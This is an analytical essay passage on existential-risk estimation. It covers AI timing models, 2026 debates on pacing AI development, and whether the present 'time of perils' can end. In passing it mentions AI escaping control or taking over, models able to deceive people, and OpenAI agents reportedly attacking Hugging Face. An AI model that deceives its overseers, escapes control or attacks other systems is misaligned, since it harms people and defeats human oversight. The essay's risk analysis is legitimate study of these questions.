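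### Covid-19 as a test

Covid reached every country, and several years have passed since its worst phase, so it offers a fair test of whether one crisis improves preparation for the next. Some preparation for another pandemic did improve. Vaccine development became faster, and many cities learned to track infections through sewage. The World Bank set up a fund in 2022 to help poorer countries detect and contain outbreaks. In May 2025, members of the World Health Organization adopted a pandemic agreement, but they postponed negotiating its hardest part, the rules for sharing samples of new pathogens and the vaccines made from them.

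Other defences weakened, most visibly in the United States. In repeated surveys, the share of American adults with a lot of trust in doctors and hospitals fell from 72% in April 2020 to 40% in January 2024. Many states limited the emergency powers of their health officials. In August 2025, the federal health department cancelled nearly $500 million of work on mRNA vaccines, the type that was ready first in 2020, and in January 2026 the country left the World Health Organization. Politics would have influenced these decisions anyway, but it is hard to imagine mRNA vaccines becoming so controversial without the pandemic.

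In March 2024, American officials found the H5N1 bird flu virus in dairy cows, and genetic evidence suggests that it had already been spreading among them for months. The government did not order nationwide testing of milk until December. The country had recently been through a pandemic and had the laboratories to respond quickly, but farmers had little reason to cooperate and officials were slow to make them.

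Covid also weakened defences against other dangers. American and Russian inspectors stopped visiting each other's nuclear bases in 2020 because of the pandemic. When the United States tried to resume the visits in 2022, Russia refused, complaining that sanctions over the war in Ukraine made it hard for its own inspectors to travel. Russia then suspended the treaty that allowed the visits in 2023, so the pandemic itself probably prevented no more than three years of inspections. But that period included the months before the invasion of Ukraine, when reliable information was especially valuable.

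The number of people who urgently lacked food also rose, from 135 million in 2019 to 155 million in 2020 across 55 countries and territories. The number who lacked it mainly because of economic trouble, often due to Covid, rose from 24 million to about 40 million. Governments worldwide also borrowed heavily. Public debt rose from about 84% of the world's yearly output to nearly 100% in 2020, which left many governments with less to spend when prices soared in 2022.

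Sundaram and Mani, however, credit Covid and the war in Ukraine with making governments pay more attention to global catastrophes. They cite the 2022 American law that led to RAND's assessment. But attention helps only if governments go beyond assessing the risks and act on them, for example by building stockpiles.

Covid seems to have improved scientists' ability to respond to the next pandemic but reduced people's willingness to let them do it. These effects could cancel out. If better vaccines cut the failure rate of the response layer by a third, from 10% to 6.7%, and distrust then raised it by half, it would be back at 10%. Both fractions are invented, and the balance surely differs between countries, so South Korea and the United States, for example, should get different adjustments.

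In 2022, after more than two years of Covid, the superforecasters estimated a 1% chance of a catastrophic natural pandemic, so their estimate already reflects much of Covid's effect on defences. An assessor who raised or lowered it because of Covid would risk counting the same effect twice. Only later changes, such as the American withdrawal and the cancelled vaccine research, justify a further adjustment.

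## Accounting for when each danger arrives

Every estimate so far gives a danger one probability for a long period, without distinguishing between its arrival in 2030 and in 2090. The date matters because people may be better prepared later, and because getting past one danger may help them with the next.

### Dangers that last and dangers that pass

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom divided existential risks into two kinds. State risk accumulates for as long as a condition lasts. Each year that nuclear arsenals exist, for example, brings another chance of war. Transition risk, which he called step risk, comes once, during a change such as the creation of superhuman AI. Delaying a transition gives people time to prepare for it, but state risk keeps accumulating while they wait.

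Nuclear war, natural pandemics and famine are clearly state risks. AI is a pure transition risk only if the first superhuman system either causes a catastrophe or helps to prevent all later ones. If many groups build such systems over many years, and any of them could go wrong, the danger recurs every year. Once thousands of people can make an engineered pathogen, somebody might release one in any year. The yearly rates that GovAI and the Forecasting Research Institute estimated therefore suit that danger better than a single figure for a transition, although engineered pathogens are often listed as transition risks.

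### Which danger to meet first

Bostrom pointed out that if humanity faces AI first, it might face fewer dangers afterward, since safe superhuman AI could reduce the later ones. But facing AI earlier also leaves less time to make it safe, which could make AI itself more dangerous.

McAleese (2022) quantified this dilemma in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* He used Ord's estimates for nuclear war, environmental damage, natural pandemics and other natural hazards to calculate a state risk of 0.003% a year. For AI, he guessed that a superhuman system built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of safety research would lower that chance by about one percentage point. On these figures, a year's delay removes about 300 times as much risk as it adds. If there were no other dangers, humanity could wait a thousand years with little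 harm.

Ord's estimates for engineered pandemics and other new technologies, however, add up to about 8% over the century. Suppose that safe AI would prevent all of these catastrophes if it came first, and that AI itself carries a 10% risk. If AI comes first, the chance of surviving everything is 90%. If it comes last, the chance is 0.92 × 0.90 = 83%. AI should then come first unless hurrying it raises its own risk above about 17%. At McAleese's rate of one percentage point a year, losing seven years of research would raise the risk to that level. He concludes that hurrying AI to change the sequence could easily backfire. He would rather slow the other dangerous technologies, which changes the sequence without reducing the time to prepare for AI.

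McAleese thinks his guesses need only be right to within a factor of ten, because the risks differ so much in size. That is accurate enough for his comparison with state risk, but not for the comparison with other technologies, whose risk of 8% a century is about 0.08% a year. If research reduced the AI risk by 0.1 percentage points a year instead of 1, a year's delay would reduce it by barely more than the risk from the other technologies in that year.

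*Superintelligence 27*, a set of notes from an online reading group on Bostrom's book, records an objection to the idea that state risk is low. Astronomers see no sign of alien civilizations, so something must stop nearly all of them from spreading through space. An AI that destroyed its makers could spread as visibly as they would have, so AI is probably not the obstacle. If the obstacle lies ahead of humanity, it is more likely to be another danger that comes before superhuman AI. This is a weak reason to raise any particular estimate, because the obstacle may have been the origin of life, which is behind us, and an AI could kill its makers without leaving their planet.

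Genetic engineering might reduce the danger from AI if it came first. McAleese suggests that people born with much greater intelligence could be better at making AI safe. But a child born in 2027 would probably not be doing research before about 2050, and he doubts that the first of these researchers would be ready in time if AI progress is fast.

### How long to wait

Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) weighs accumulating state risk against the one-off risk from AI. A calculation of this kind needs only three numbers, all invented here. Other dangers cost s = 0.2% a year until safe AI exists, and nothing afterwards. The transition to AI carries a risk of a = 10% if it happens now, and preparation reduces that risk by k = 5% of its current value each year. If people wait t years:

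chance of survival = e^(−st) × (1 − a·e^(−kt))

The first factor is the chance of surviving the wait, and the second is the chance of surviving the transition. As a share of the chance of reaching the transition, one more year of waiting gains k times the remaining transition risk r and costs s times the chance of surviving the transition. Waiting stops paying when the two are equal:

k·r = s·(1 − r), so r = s/(s + k)

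Here that is 0.2/5.2, or about 3.8%.

| Years of waiting | Chance of surviving the wait | Remaining transition risk | Overall chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10% | 90% |
| 5 | 99.0% | 7.8% | 91.3% |
| 10 | 98.0% | 6.1% | 92.1% |
| 19.1 | 96.3% | 3.8% | 92.5% |
| 30 | 94.2% | 2.2% | 92.1% |
| 50 | 90.5% | 0.8% | 89.7% |

The best delay is about 19 years, but half the benefit comes in the first five. Waiting 10 years is as good as waiting 30, so nobody needs to find the exact date. Waiting 50 years is slightly worse than not waiting at all. If the other dangers exceed about 0.56% a year, no delay is better than not waiting.

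The yearly risk from other dangers depends on whether the assessor counts global or existential catastrophes. For global catastrophe, the starting set without AI implies roughly 0.08% to 0.3% a year, so 0.2% is reasonable. For existential catastrophe, Ord's figures without AI imply about 0.09%, and the best delay becomes 35 years. The risk may also rise during the delay. If AI that is not yet superhuman helped people make weapons, and the yearly risk doubled from 0.2% to 0.4%, the best delay would fall to six years.

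The calculation also assumes that safe AI would end every other danger. If it would remove only half of them, waiting would give up only half as much protection, and the best delay would rise to about 33 years. In this calculation, doubting that AI can prevent wars or plagues is therefore a reason to wait longer, though some people may take it as a reason to worry less about AI.

Preparation may not remove all of the transition risk either. If five of the ten percentage points remained no matter how long people prepared, the best delay would be about six years and would raise the chance of survival by only 0.2 percentage points. Finally, the formula is for one decision-maker choosing one date, but several companies and governments each choose their own, and rivalry between states makes it hard to agree on a common date.

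### Whether waiting improves preparation

The most important assumption is that preparation reduces the risk by 5% a year, and there is hardly any evidence for it. If the reduction is less than 1.8% a year, delay isn't worthwhile because people gain too little from it. If it is 50% a year, the best delay is only about six years because people are soon ready. A rate of 5% gives almost the longest delay, so 19 years isn't a typical result.

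Waiting could even make the transition more dangerous. McAleese worries that a pause would create a "hardware overhang", a stock of cheap, powerful chips not yet used to build superhuman AI. When the pause ended, many more groups could afford to build it, including small ones with no safety staff, and they would probably race. According to the notes on Bostrom's book, enough computing power also lets developers succeed by brute force, without understanding what they have built. A pause in training that doesn't also limit chip production may therefore reduce the danger less than its length suggests.

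The rate surely changes over time too. Amodei considers the 2023 call for a pause premature because the models of that time could not act as coherent agents or deceive people. He compares studying the dangers of those models to learning human psychology from bacteria (Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). The argument is plausible for research that needs capable models to experiment on. It applies less to laws, inspections and security against theft, which governments and companies could have begun working on in 2023.

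### Counting only people alive today

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks how long people alive today can expect to live, rather than whether humanity survives. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from diseases and ageing that superintelligence might cure. Bostrom therefore rejects the comparison to Russian roulette and instead compares building superintelligence to a risky operation for a heart condition that will otherwise kill the patient.

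Suppose that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If it kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching it now, compared with never launching it, lengthens the average remaining life if:

(1 − chance that it kills everyone) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below 97%. If the new medicine added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%, which is still far above most published estimates of the danger.

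The same change of question also alters the delay calculation, because ordinary death now counts as state risk. With an average of 40 years left to live, the state risk is about 2.5% a year instead of 0.2%. If preparation still reduces the AI risk by 5% a year, delay is worthwhile only when that risk is above roughly a third.

In many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best course is to develop the first systems capable of general human-level work quickly, then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to go fastest just after these systems exist, because researchers can then test them and use them to help with the research. He assumes very rapid progress for some weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and much slower progress after that. In a version with safety tests, the length of the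 pause depends on the results, so systems that keep failing stay unreleased for longer. He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

These results depend on whose interests count. Old and sick people have more reason to hurry than healthy young ones, and everyone would have less reason if ordinary medicine could slow ageing. The analysis gives no weight to future generations. In a comment on the paper, Bostrom said he would not argue that this is the correct stance, or the one he would endorse overall. He had also planned to analyse the timing that minimises existential risk, but set it aside because the paper was already long. He notes in the paper that he found in 2003 that even very long delays can be best if future people matter and the delay makes survival more likely.

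Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls Bostrom's paper an argument for accelerating AI and finds that position abhorrent. This is a little unfair, because the paper often recommends a pause, though its models do often favour reaching that pause sooner. Someone assessing the danger to humanity as a whole should use the survival calculation. Bostrom's paper is more useful for explaining why reasonable people who agree about the risk may still disagree about the date. Binder had reached a similar but more worrying conclusion, that people who care mainly about their own survival should accept bigger gambles with AI. Better safety techniques could then encourage them to launch sooner, cancelling some of the benefit.

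### A century of change in a decade

People may have to face several transitions at once, regardless of when they would prefer to face them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI could produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. Governments would then have to deal with new weapons, attempts to seize power and questions about the rights of digital minds in quick succession.

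The argument compares two growth rates. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. The number of AI systems that companies can run at a given level of ability grows about 25-fold a year, because running a system gets ten times cheaper and the available computing power grows 2.5-fold. While AI contributes little to research, its growth hardly affects the total. Once AI contributes as much as people do, total research effort starts to grow at roughly AI's rate.

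Research progress grows more slowly than research effort, because discoveries get harder to make and researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work. Allowing for both, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that achieving a century of progress in a decade would require research effort to increase 600-fold in that time. They raise this to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. In their conservative scenario, research effort grows fivefold a year for the decade after AI matches human researchers, or about ten-million-fold in total.

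To show what faster technological progress might be like, "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" describes the events of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into ten years. About 200 days separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first test of an atomic bomb. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and the Soviet naval officer Vasili Arkhipov has less than an hour to persuade his submarine's captain not to fire a nuclear torpedo. Machines would speed up, but people would still think, sleep and hold elections at the usual pace.

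Fitting dangerous transitions into a shorter period doesn't automatically raise the total risk. Suppose humanity faces five transitions, each with a 5% risk of catastrophe, spread over 50 years in which other dangers carry a 0.1% risk of catastrophe each year. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 26%. If all five transitions came within five years and each still carried a 5% risk, the chance would fall to 23%, because there would be less time for the other dangers to strike. But if haste raised the risk of each transition to 8%, the total would be 34%. The five-year total would match the 50-year total if each transition carried a risk of about 5.9%, so even a small loss of preparation could outweigh the benefit of the shorter period. These totals don't allow for one catastrophe weakening people just before the next, which is also more likely when the transitions come close together.

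There are good reasons to expect slower progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that drug trials and particle physics can't speed up as much as mathematics, and that there is only about an even chance of AI research feeding back into ever faster AI progress. They reply that average progress can still be very fast if some fields advance quickly enough. This supports a century's worth of progress in total, but not in every field. Some dangers may therefore arrive much later than the overall figure suggests, and defences that depend on slow experiments, such as vaccines, may also be late.

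Inventions also take time to spread. The first American power stations opened in the 1880s, but factories gained most from electricity in the 1920s, after owners had rebuilt them around small electric motors. Amodei himself thinks that many social effects of powerful AI could come a few years after the technology. This delay is a good reason to expect mass unemployment later. It is less reassuring about weapons or AI that escapes control, because a single laboratory or army can cause those dangers long before most companies have changed how they work.

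### The 2026 argument over pace

In January 2026, Amodei called stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He wrote that if one company held back, others would build the same systems almost as fast, and if every company in the democracies held back, authoritarian states would carry on. He thought only a slight slowdown was possible, because the democracies could deny those states advanced chips, gain a lead of a few years and use some of that time to proceed more carefully. In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared politicians to Tolkien's Treebeard, who takes a whole day to say hello.

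In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. They said that the world lacked such tools and that competition kept each company and country from slowing down alone. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) went further on 12 September and called for slower improvement in what AI models can do. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he thought that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*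 reports that he wanted the time for better day-to-day security and monitoring, work on making models behave as intended, research into what happens inside them, and more testing.

Whether a year or two would be enough depends on how quickly preparation reduces the risk. If each year cuts the risk by 5%, two years lower a 10% transition risk only to about 9%. If each year halves it, two years lower it to 2.5%. Amodei evidently believes the rate is closer to the second. Researchers may well learn more per year from present models than they did from earlier ones, but nobody has measured how quickly safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe.

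He changed his mind more about the need for a slowdown than about the obstacles to one. He still wanted to keep advanced chips from China so that the democracies would not lose their lead, and he hoped that governments would negotiate limits later. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him, but the American and Chinese governments, which matter most, did not. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump refused and said that "whoever wins AI wins". China called the proposal a "Cold War playbook", and the state newspaper *Global Times* described it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. On 29 September, the leading American companies signed a voluntary agreement at the White House to police themselves.

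#### Waiting periods and pauses

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei set out principles for legislation. He argued that the chance of AI causing a disaster depends on what developers and governments do, and is not fixed like the odds in a dice roll. The proposal most relevant to timing is a compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to help develop the next one. Anthropic already waits 14 days before using its most advanced new models this way, except for safety work.

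If a company would otherwise produce a new generation every four months (an invented figure), six generations would take two years. Adding 60 to 90 days to each would extend that by about a year to a year and a half, which is roughly the extra time Amodei asked for in September. The real delay would probably be shorter, because developers could keep using older models during the wait.

Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that the company moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to working on safety and security, and began training sensitive models on isolated computers to make them harder to steal. Smaller experiments continued, and Amodei said no safety incident had caused the delay. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office*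 (2026), a hostile account, adds that Anthropic paused general releases of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse.

If every developer in the world had waited those six weeks, the calculated chance of survival would have risen by about 0.04 percentage points at 5% a year, or by about 0.75 points if a year of preparation halves the risk. But only one company waited, and Amodei called its delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. With gaps that small, one company's delay may change who builds the next system more than when somebody builds it. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

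On the same day as Amodei's essay, OpenAI's leaders Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a different kind of limit, under which the companies would agree how far AI may surpass people and prove that their safeguards work before crossing each threshold. Their proposal resembles Bostrom's model with safety tests, in which the length of the wait depends on the evidence. It would work only if the tests could detect a dangerous system and the company would stop when a system failed.

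#### The opponents

David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", in which large companies use the rules to shut out small ones. Audits and waiting periods are fixed costs, which a large company with one family of models can absorb more easily than a business with many small custom ones. The objection is strong, and Anthropic had a lot to protect, having raised $81.3 billion on the stock market only 11 days earlier. An exemption for small models could reduce the burden, but small models that anyone can download and alter carry their own risks. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complained that Amodei worried about controlling AI but not about controlling the officials who would have the power to switch it off.

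Others think the plan does too little. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts Amodei's view that careful management and moderate caution can make the risks very small. He also argues that by racing to the front to set a good example, Anthropic makes its competitors race too. If Mowshowitz is right, a few months of preparation at each stage would not reduce the transition risk by much, and Anthropic's presence in the race has shortened the time available to prepare.

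Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reports that Congress had passed no new law on the subject by 2 December. It also reports that many OpenAI and Anthropic employees believed their companies could no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. Anthropic plans to start its postponed training in January 2027, but Amodei has said the company will wait longer if its security and safety work isn't far enough along.

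## Judging whether the dangerous period can end

Making AI safe, or waiting until people know how to, achieves much less if humanity then faces just as much danger in every later century. Ord's one in six covers only a hundred years. If the same risk returned each century, humanity would have a 16% chance of surviving ten centuries, because (5/6)¹⁰ ≈ 0.16, and about one chance in 80 million of surviving a hundred. For a constant risk r per century:

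expected number of further centuries = (1 − r)/r

If the risk of existential catastrophe stayed at one in six per century, humanity would survive an average of 5 full centuries before one occurred, compared with 999 if the risk were one in 1,000. Anyone who cares about the distant future therefore needs to know whether the risk will fall, as well as how high it is now.

The "time of perils" hypothesis is that existential risk is unusually high now and will later fall to a very low level. The name comes from a passage in Sagan's *Pale Blue Dot* (1994). He thought that civilizations get through this period only if they limit what people may do with science. In 2011 Parfit called the present the "hinge of history". He thought that if people acted wisely for the next few centuries, humanity would survive its most dangerous period and could then spread through the galaxy. Ord dates the start of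 the period to the first atomic test, in July 1945. He doesn't expect it to last more than a few centuries, because either people will reduce a risk this high or it will destroy them. He is right, but we can't infer from this which will happen.

### What lower risk is worth

The philosopher David Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, used a model of Ord's to show how much depends on a fall in risk. Suppose that every century humanity survives has the same value v, that every century has the same risk r, and that every catastrophe means extinction. Someone then finds a way to remove a fraction f of this century's risk without changing the risk in later centuries. The value of doing so follows in four steps:

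1. At the start of any century, the expected value of the future is v(1 − r)/r, which is the expected number of centuries times the value of each.
2. If humanity survives this century, it gains v for this century and v(1 − r)/r for the later ones, which add up to v/r.
3. Removing the fraction f raises the chance of surviving this century by f × r.
4. The gain is therefore f × r × v/r = f × v.

Halving a 20% risk and halving a 2% risk are each worth half a century of human existence. Halving the higher risk removes more risk, but the expected future is shorter, and the two effects cancel out. If people can remove only a fixed number of percentage points, a higher risk makes prevention less valuable. Removing one point is worth a twentieth of a century when the risk is 20%, and half a century when it is 2%.

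Changing the other assumptions adds little to the value of reducing risk while the risk stays at 20% per century. If value grows linearly, so that the tenth century from now is ten times as valuable as this one and the hundredth a hundred times, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth half a century at today's value. Removing a tenth of the risk in every future century, with no growth in value, is worth only five ninths of a century.

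A fall in risk makes far more difference. Suppose the danger lasts for N centuries, and the risk then drops to q per century forever. The value of removing a fraction f of this century's risk becomes:

f·v·[1 − (1 − r)^N] + f·r·(1 − r)^(N−1) × v(1 − q)/q

The first part is the benefit during the dangerous period, which is at most f·v. The second is the extra chance of reaching safety, multiplied by the value of a safe future. The table uses Thorstad's figures for the value, in centuries of human existence, of removing a tenth of a 20% risk. If the risk never fell, every entry would be 0.1.

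| Risk per century after the fall | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 |

The risk must therefore fall soon and by a very large amount. Someone who faces a 20% chance of death each day for a weekend has good reason to spend heavily on protection, because the chance of surviving both days is 64%. If the same danger lasted a year, almost no protection would help. A short dangerous period also changes how the value of reducing risk depends on the level of risk. If the danger lasts two centuries, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth about eight times as much when the risk is 20% a century as when it is 2%.

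The argument is about whether preventing extinction is vastly more important than, say, fighting malaria, not whether prevention is worthwhile at all. Cutting a 20% extinction risk by a tenth lowers it by two percentage points, which on average saves 160 million people out of 8 billion. Thorstad accepts that some prevention may be worth its cost for the sake of people alive today. Someone whose main concern is global catastrophe can reach the same conclusion without knowing whether the danger ever ends.

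### Detection, defence and lasting institutions

Carl Shulman, who researches AI and existential risk, thinks the risk will probably approach zero within a few centuries if civilization survives. He expects that people will detect pathogens cheaply and block their spread, and that countries outside a nuclear war will have the technology to withstand its effects on the climate. Local factories would help industry recover from a disaster, and AI systems could enforce a ban on weapons for billions of years.

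His most detailed case is about disease. *Envisioning a world immune to global catastrophic biological risks* (Shulman, 2020) proposes making enough cheap tests to check everyone for any pathogen, and giving buildings in rich countries protection modelled on the most secure laboratories. These defences could work against a disease nobody has seen before, and they give an attacker little help. If each infected person would otherwise infect three others, stopping more than two thirds of those infections makes the epidemic shrink. But testing people would not stop an organism that spreads through soil and wild animals, as mirror bacteria might.

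Leopold Aschenbrenner gave a more general reason in 2020, using an economic model in which risk rises with consumption and falls with spending on safety:

risk = constant × (consumption)^ε ÷ (safety output)^β

As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose, so they should devote more of their effort to safety. Under some conditions, the risk rises for a while and then falls towards zero. Much depends on the exponents on consumption (ε) and safety output. If both are 1, doubling consumption and tripling safety output cuts the risk by a third, but if ε is 2 instead, the same changes raise it by a third.

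In *High risk, low reward* (2023), Thorstad calls this one of the best arguments for a fall in risk, but he raises several objections. People who fear AI and engineered disease are worried about risks from technology rather than consumption, and the model's results may not hold for those risks. Safety research can also create dangers, since anyone who can push an asteroid away from Earth may be able to push one towards it. Finally, the model assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety. Every country benefits when another pays to prevent extinction, so each is tempted to leave the cost to others. This last objection is the most troubling, because some pandemic defences declined after Covid, which suggests that even a recent disaster doesn't reliably persuade governments to pay.

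Some risks have fallen sharply. The chance of dying on a commercial flight fell about fortyfold, from about one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–22. But investigators could learn from each crash, whereas nobody would be left to learn from an extinction. Bostrom made a similar point in 2002, writing that trial and error with smaller disasters had shaped people's attitudes to risk. Researchers can still learn from near misses and laboratory tests, though these reveal less than a full crash investigation.

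A lasting fall in risk also needs lasting institutions. The world's stock of nuclear warheads dropped from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000 today, but the last treaty limiting the two largest arsenals has expired. Thorstad doubts that an institution founded now, or its successors, could last for millions of years. Shulman's AI enforcers are an answer to this, because software could in principle copy itself exactly and keep the same goal indefinitely. However, a system that nobody could remove might also preserve a tyranny forever, which Ord counts as an existential catastrophe.

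### Other planets and wiser people

Sagan thought every surviving civilization would have to settle other worlds. If ten settlements each had a 20% chance of destruction in a century, and their fates were independent, the chance of losing all ten would be about one in 10 million. But if just 0.2 percentage points of each settlement's 20% came from something that would destroy all ten together, the chance of losing all ten would be at least 0.2%, about 20,000 times higher.

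Thorstad objects that the dangers people fear most could also reach settlements on other planets. Settlements would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risk at only one in 10,000 a century. An AI that could take over Earth could presumably reach Mars. Thorstad says the same of attackers with an engineered pathogen, but his objection is weaker here because a trip to Mars takes more than half a year. A disease that kills within weeks would be noticed on the way, so only one that stayed hidden for many months could get through. Settlements also create new dangers, such as wars between planets.

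Distance offers more protection between stars, because even a signal takes years to arrive. David Mathers gives at least a 25% chance that the risk would fall below one in 100,000 per century with about 60 expanding colonies around different stars. He also thinks people might never settle other stars, because nobody on Earth would gain much from it. Thorstad expects this protection to take many thousands of years, which is too slow to save a civilization facing a 20% risk every century.

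The dangerous period might end if humanity becomes wiser. Sagan blamed the danger on power that had grown faster than wisdom, and Ord hopes that humanity as a whole will become more patient, prudent and united, even if individuals don't. Thorstad asks why anyone should expect this and how far it would lower the risk. He argues that a world government would represent at most about twenty times as many people as some of today's larger countries, so uniting humanity could make prevention at most about twenty times as important to those in charge. He thinks this is far too little to reduce the risk enough to end the dangerous period.

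That probably understates what unity could do. A united humanity would have no rival states to fight a nuclear war or race to build AI, so unity would remove a cause of danger as well as strengthening the motive to prevent it. But Thorstad is right to ask how humanity would unite, and relations between the great powers in 2026 give little reason to expect it.

### Aligned AI

Many people who expect the danger to end think that "aligned" AI, which does what people want or at least shares their values, will end it. Such a system might detect attacks, invent defences, enforce treaties and stop anyone from building a hostile rival. Thorstad sets this argument aside in a footnote because he thinks it raises too many questions to settle in one paper. His case against expecting the danger to fall therefore leaves out the reason his opponents rely on most.

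Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, split that reason into 18 premises. Some are about the danger now, such as whether aligned AI is much harder to build than misaligned AI. Others are about whether an aligned system could deal with every other danger and keep doing so, whether the resulting future would be good, and whether morality requires people to pursue it. The researchers did not estimate the probability of any single premise, but they thought it reasonable to give the whole argument a low probability, perhaps below 1%.

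If all 18 premises were necessary and each had a 90% chance of being true given the ones before it, the whole argument would have a 15% chance of succeeding. At 80% each, the chance would be 1.8%. Rethink Priorities calls the premises placeholders and accepts that some may not be necessary. The premises about morality and animal welfare are also not needed to judge whether the danger will end, so the chance that the danger falls should be higher than the chance that the whole argument succeeds.

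An aligned AI could still fail to bring safety. It might make people richer without making them safer, or speed up the invention of weapons more than defences. Governments might refuse to let it enforce anything. But if AI is dangerous mainly during the transition to it, it is wrong to model its risk as constant per century.

Even an analysis that gives no weight to future generations can depend on existential risk falling. Bostrom, for example, uses a figure of about 1,400 years for people's average remaining lifespan after superintelligence. If they also kept facing Ord's one-in-six risk of existential catastrophe each century, that average would be only about 400 years.

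### How small a chance is enough

Thorstad's 2022 paper concludes that the time of perils hypothesis is "probably false". The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell replies, in *Rule high stakes in, not out*, that a hypothesis that is probably false can still determine what people should do, because a 1% chance of an enormous benefit may be worth more than a guaranteed small one.

Thorstad's own table supports this. In its most favourable case, removing a tenth of the risk is worth 160 centuries. Someone who gives that case a 1% chance, and otherwise expects the risk never to fall, should value the same action at about 1.7 centuries, which is 17 times what it would be worth if the risk were certain never to fall. The favourable case adds more to the action's value than the case with no fall if its chance is above about one in 1,600.

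But 1.7 centuries is not astronomical, and much larger values require a much safer or more populous future. In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, Bentham's Bulldog (2025) replies to another of Thorstad's papers, *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2024), by assigning a 0.01% chance to a future with 10⁵² happy people. That chance alone gives an expected 10⁴⁸ people, so even a minute reduction in the risk of extinction seems to outweigh anything we could do for people now.

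In *Epistemics (Part 10)*, published in December 2025, Thorstad objects that anyone can invent a scenario with enormous stakes, such as a future in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever. Nobody gives that scenario a 1% chance, and he thinks claims about the distant future deserve tiny probabilities until someone argues for them. The strong version of the time of perils hypothesis combines four such claims: that risk is 10% to 20% this century, that it will fall within a few centuries, that it will fall by a factor of 10,000 or more, and that it will stay low for a million years or longer. Thorstad also warns that people who answer each objection by reducing the value they claim by another factor of 100 or 1,000 will eventually have none left.

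Yetter-Chappell replied in the comments that he had been explaining how expected value works, not offering evidence for 1%, and that he finds the time of perils far more credible than the carols. That seems right, since people have eradicated smallpox and dismantled most of their nuclear warheads, while there is no evidence that carols will become compulsory. Thorstad also suggests that a probability as low as 10⁻¹⁵ might be reasonable, but nobody can justify that much confidence on this subject. His demand for evidence is most reasonable for claims about the following million years, because successes like eradicating smallpox are very weak evidence about a period that long.

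*Extinction risk and longtermism*, another reply to Thorstad, puts the chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival at 5% to 10%. When a reader asked why not 0.5% or 50%, the author called the figure a subjective judgement. The essay's better argument concerns uncertainty about the yearly risk of extinction. The Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, assumed a risk of 0.1% a year, which leaves less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thought this was at least ten times too high. Someone who finds 0.1% and 0.01% equally plausible should give humanity an 18% chance of lasting 10,000 years. Using the average of the two rates would give only 0.4%, because averaging them first ignores the possibility that the risk is low.

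The same uncertainty can mislead people about the value of prevention. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 20% in every century or 0.1% in every century. Under Thorstad's formula, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth a tenth of a century in either case. But multiplying the average reduction in risk (about one percentage point) by the average value of survival (about 500 centuries) gives 5 centuries, which is 50 times too much. The error comes from combining the large risk reduction in the first case with the long future in the second. Prevention has enormous value only if risk is high now and low later in the same future.

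Preventing a disaster may also just postpone extinction. In a 2025 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is there actually a standard or convincing response to David Thorstad's criticisms*, one participant objected that nobody had modelled how reducing near-term extinction risk would raise the chance of lasting safety. Thorstad's formula assumes that safety arrives after N centuries whatever people do. If instead each century carries a 20% risk of extinction, and humanity has a 10% chance of making itself permanently safe in each century it survives, the chance of ever becoming safe is 29%. Halving this century's risk raises it to 32%, while raising the chance of success in every century from 10% to 50% would raise it to 67%.

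### The vulnerable world hypothesis

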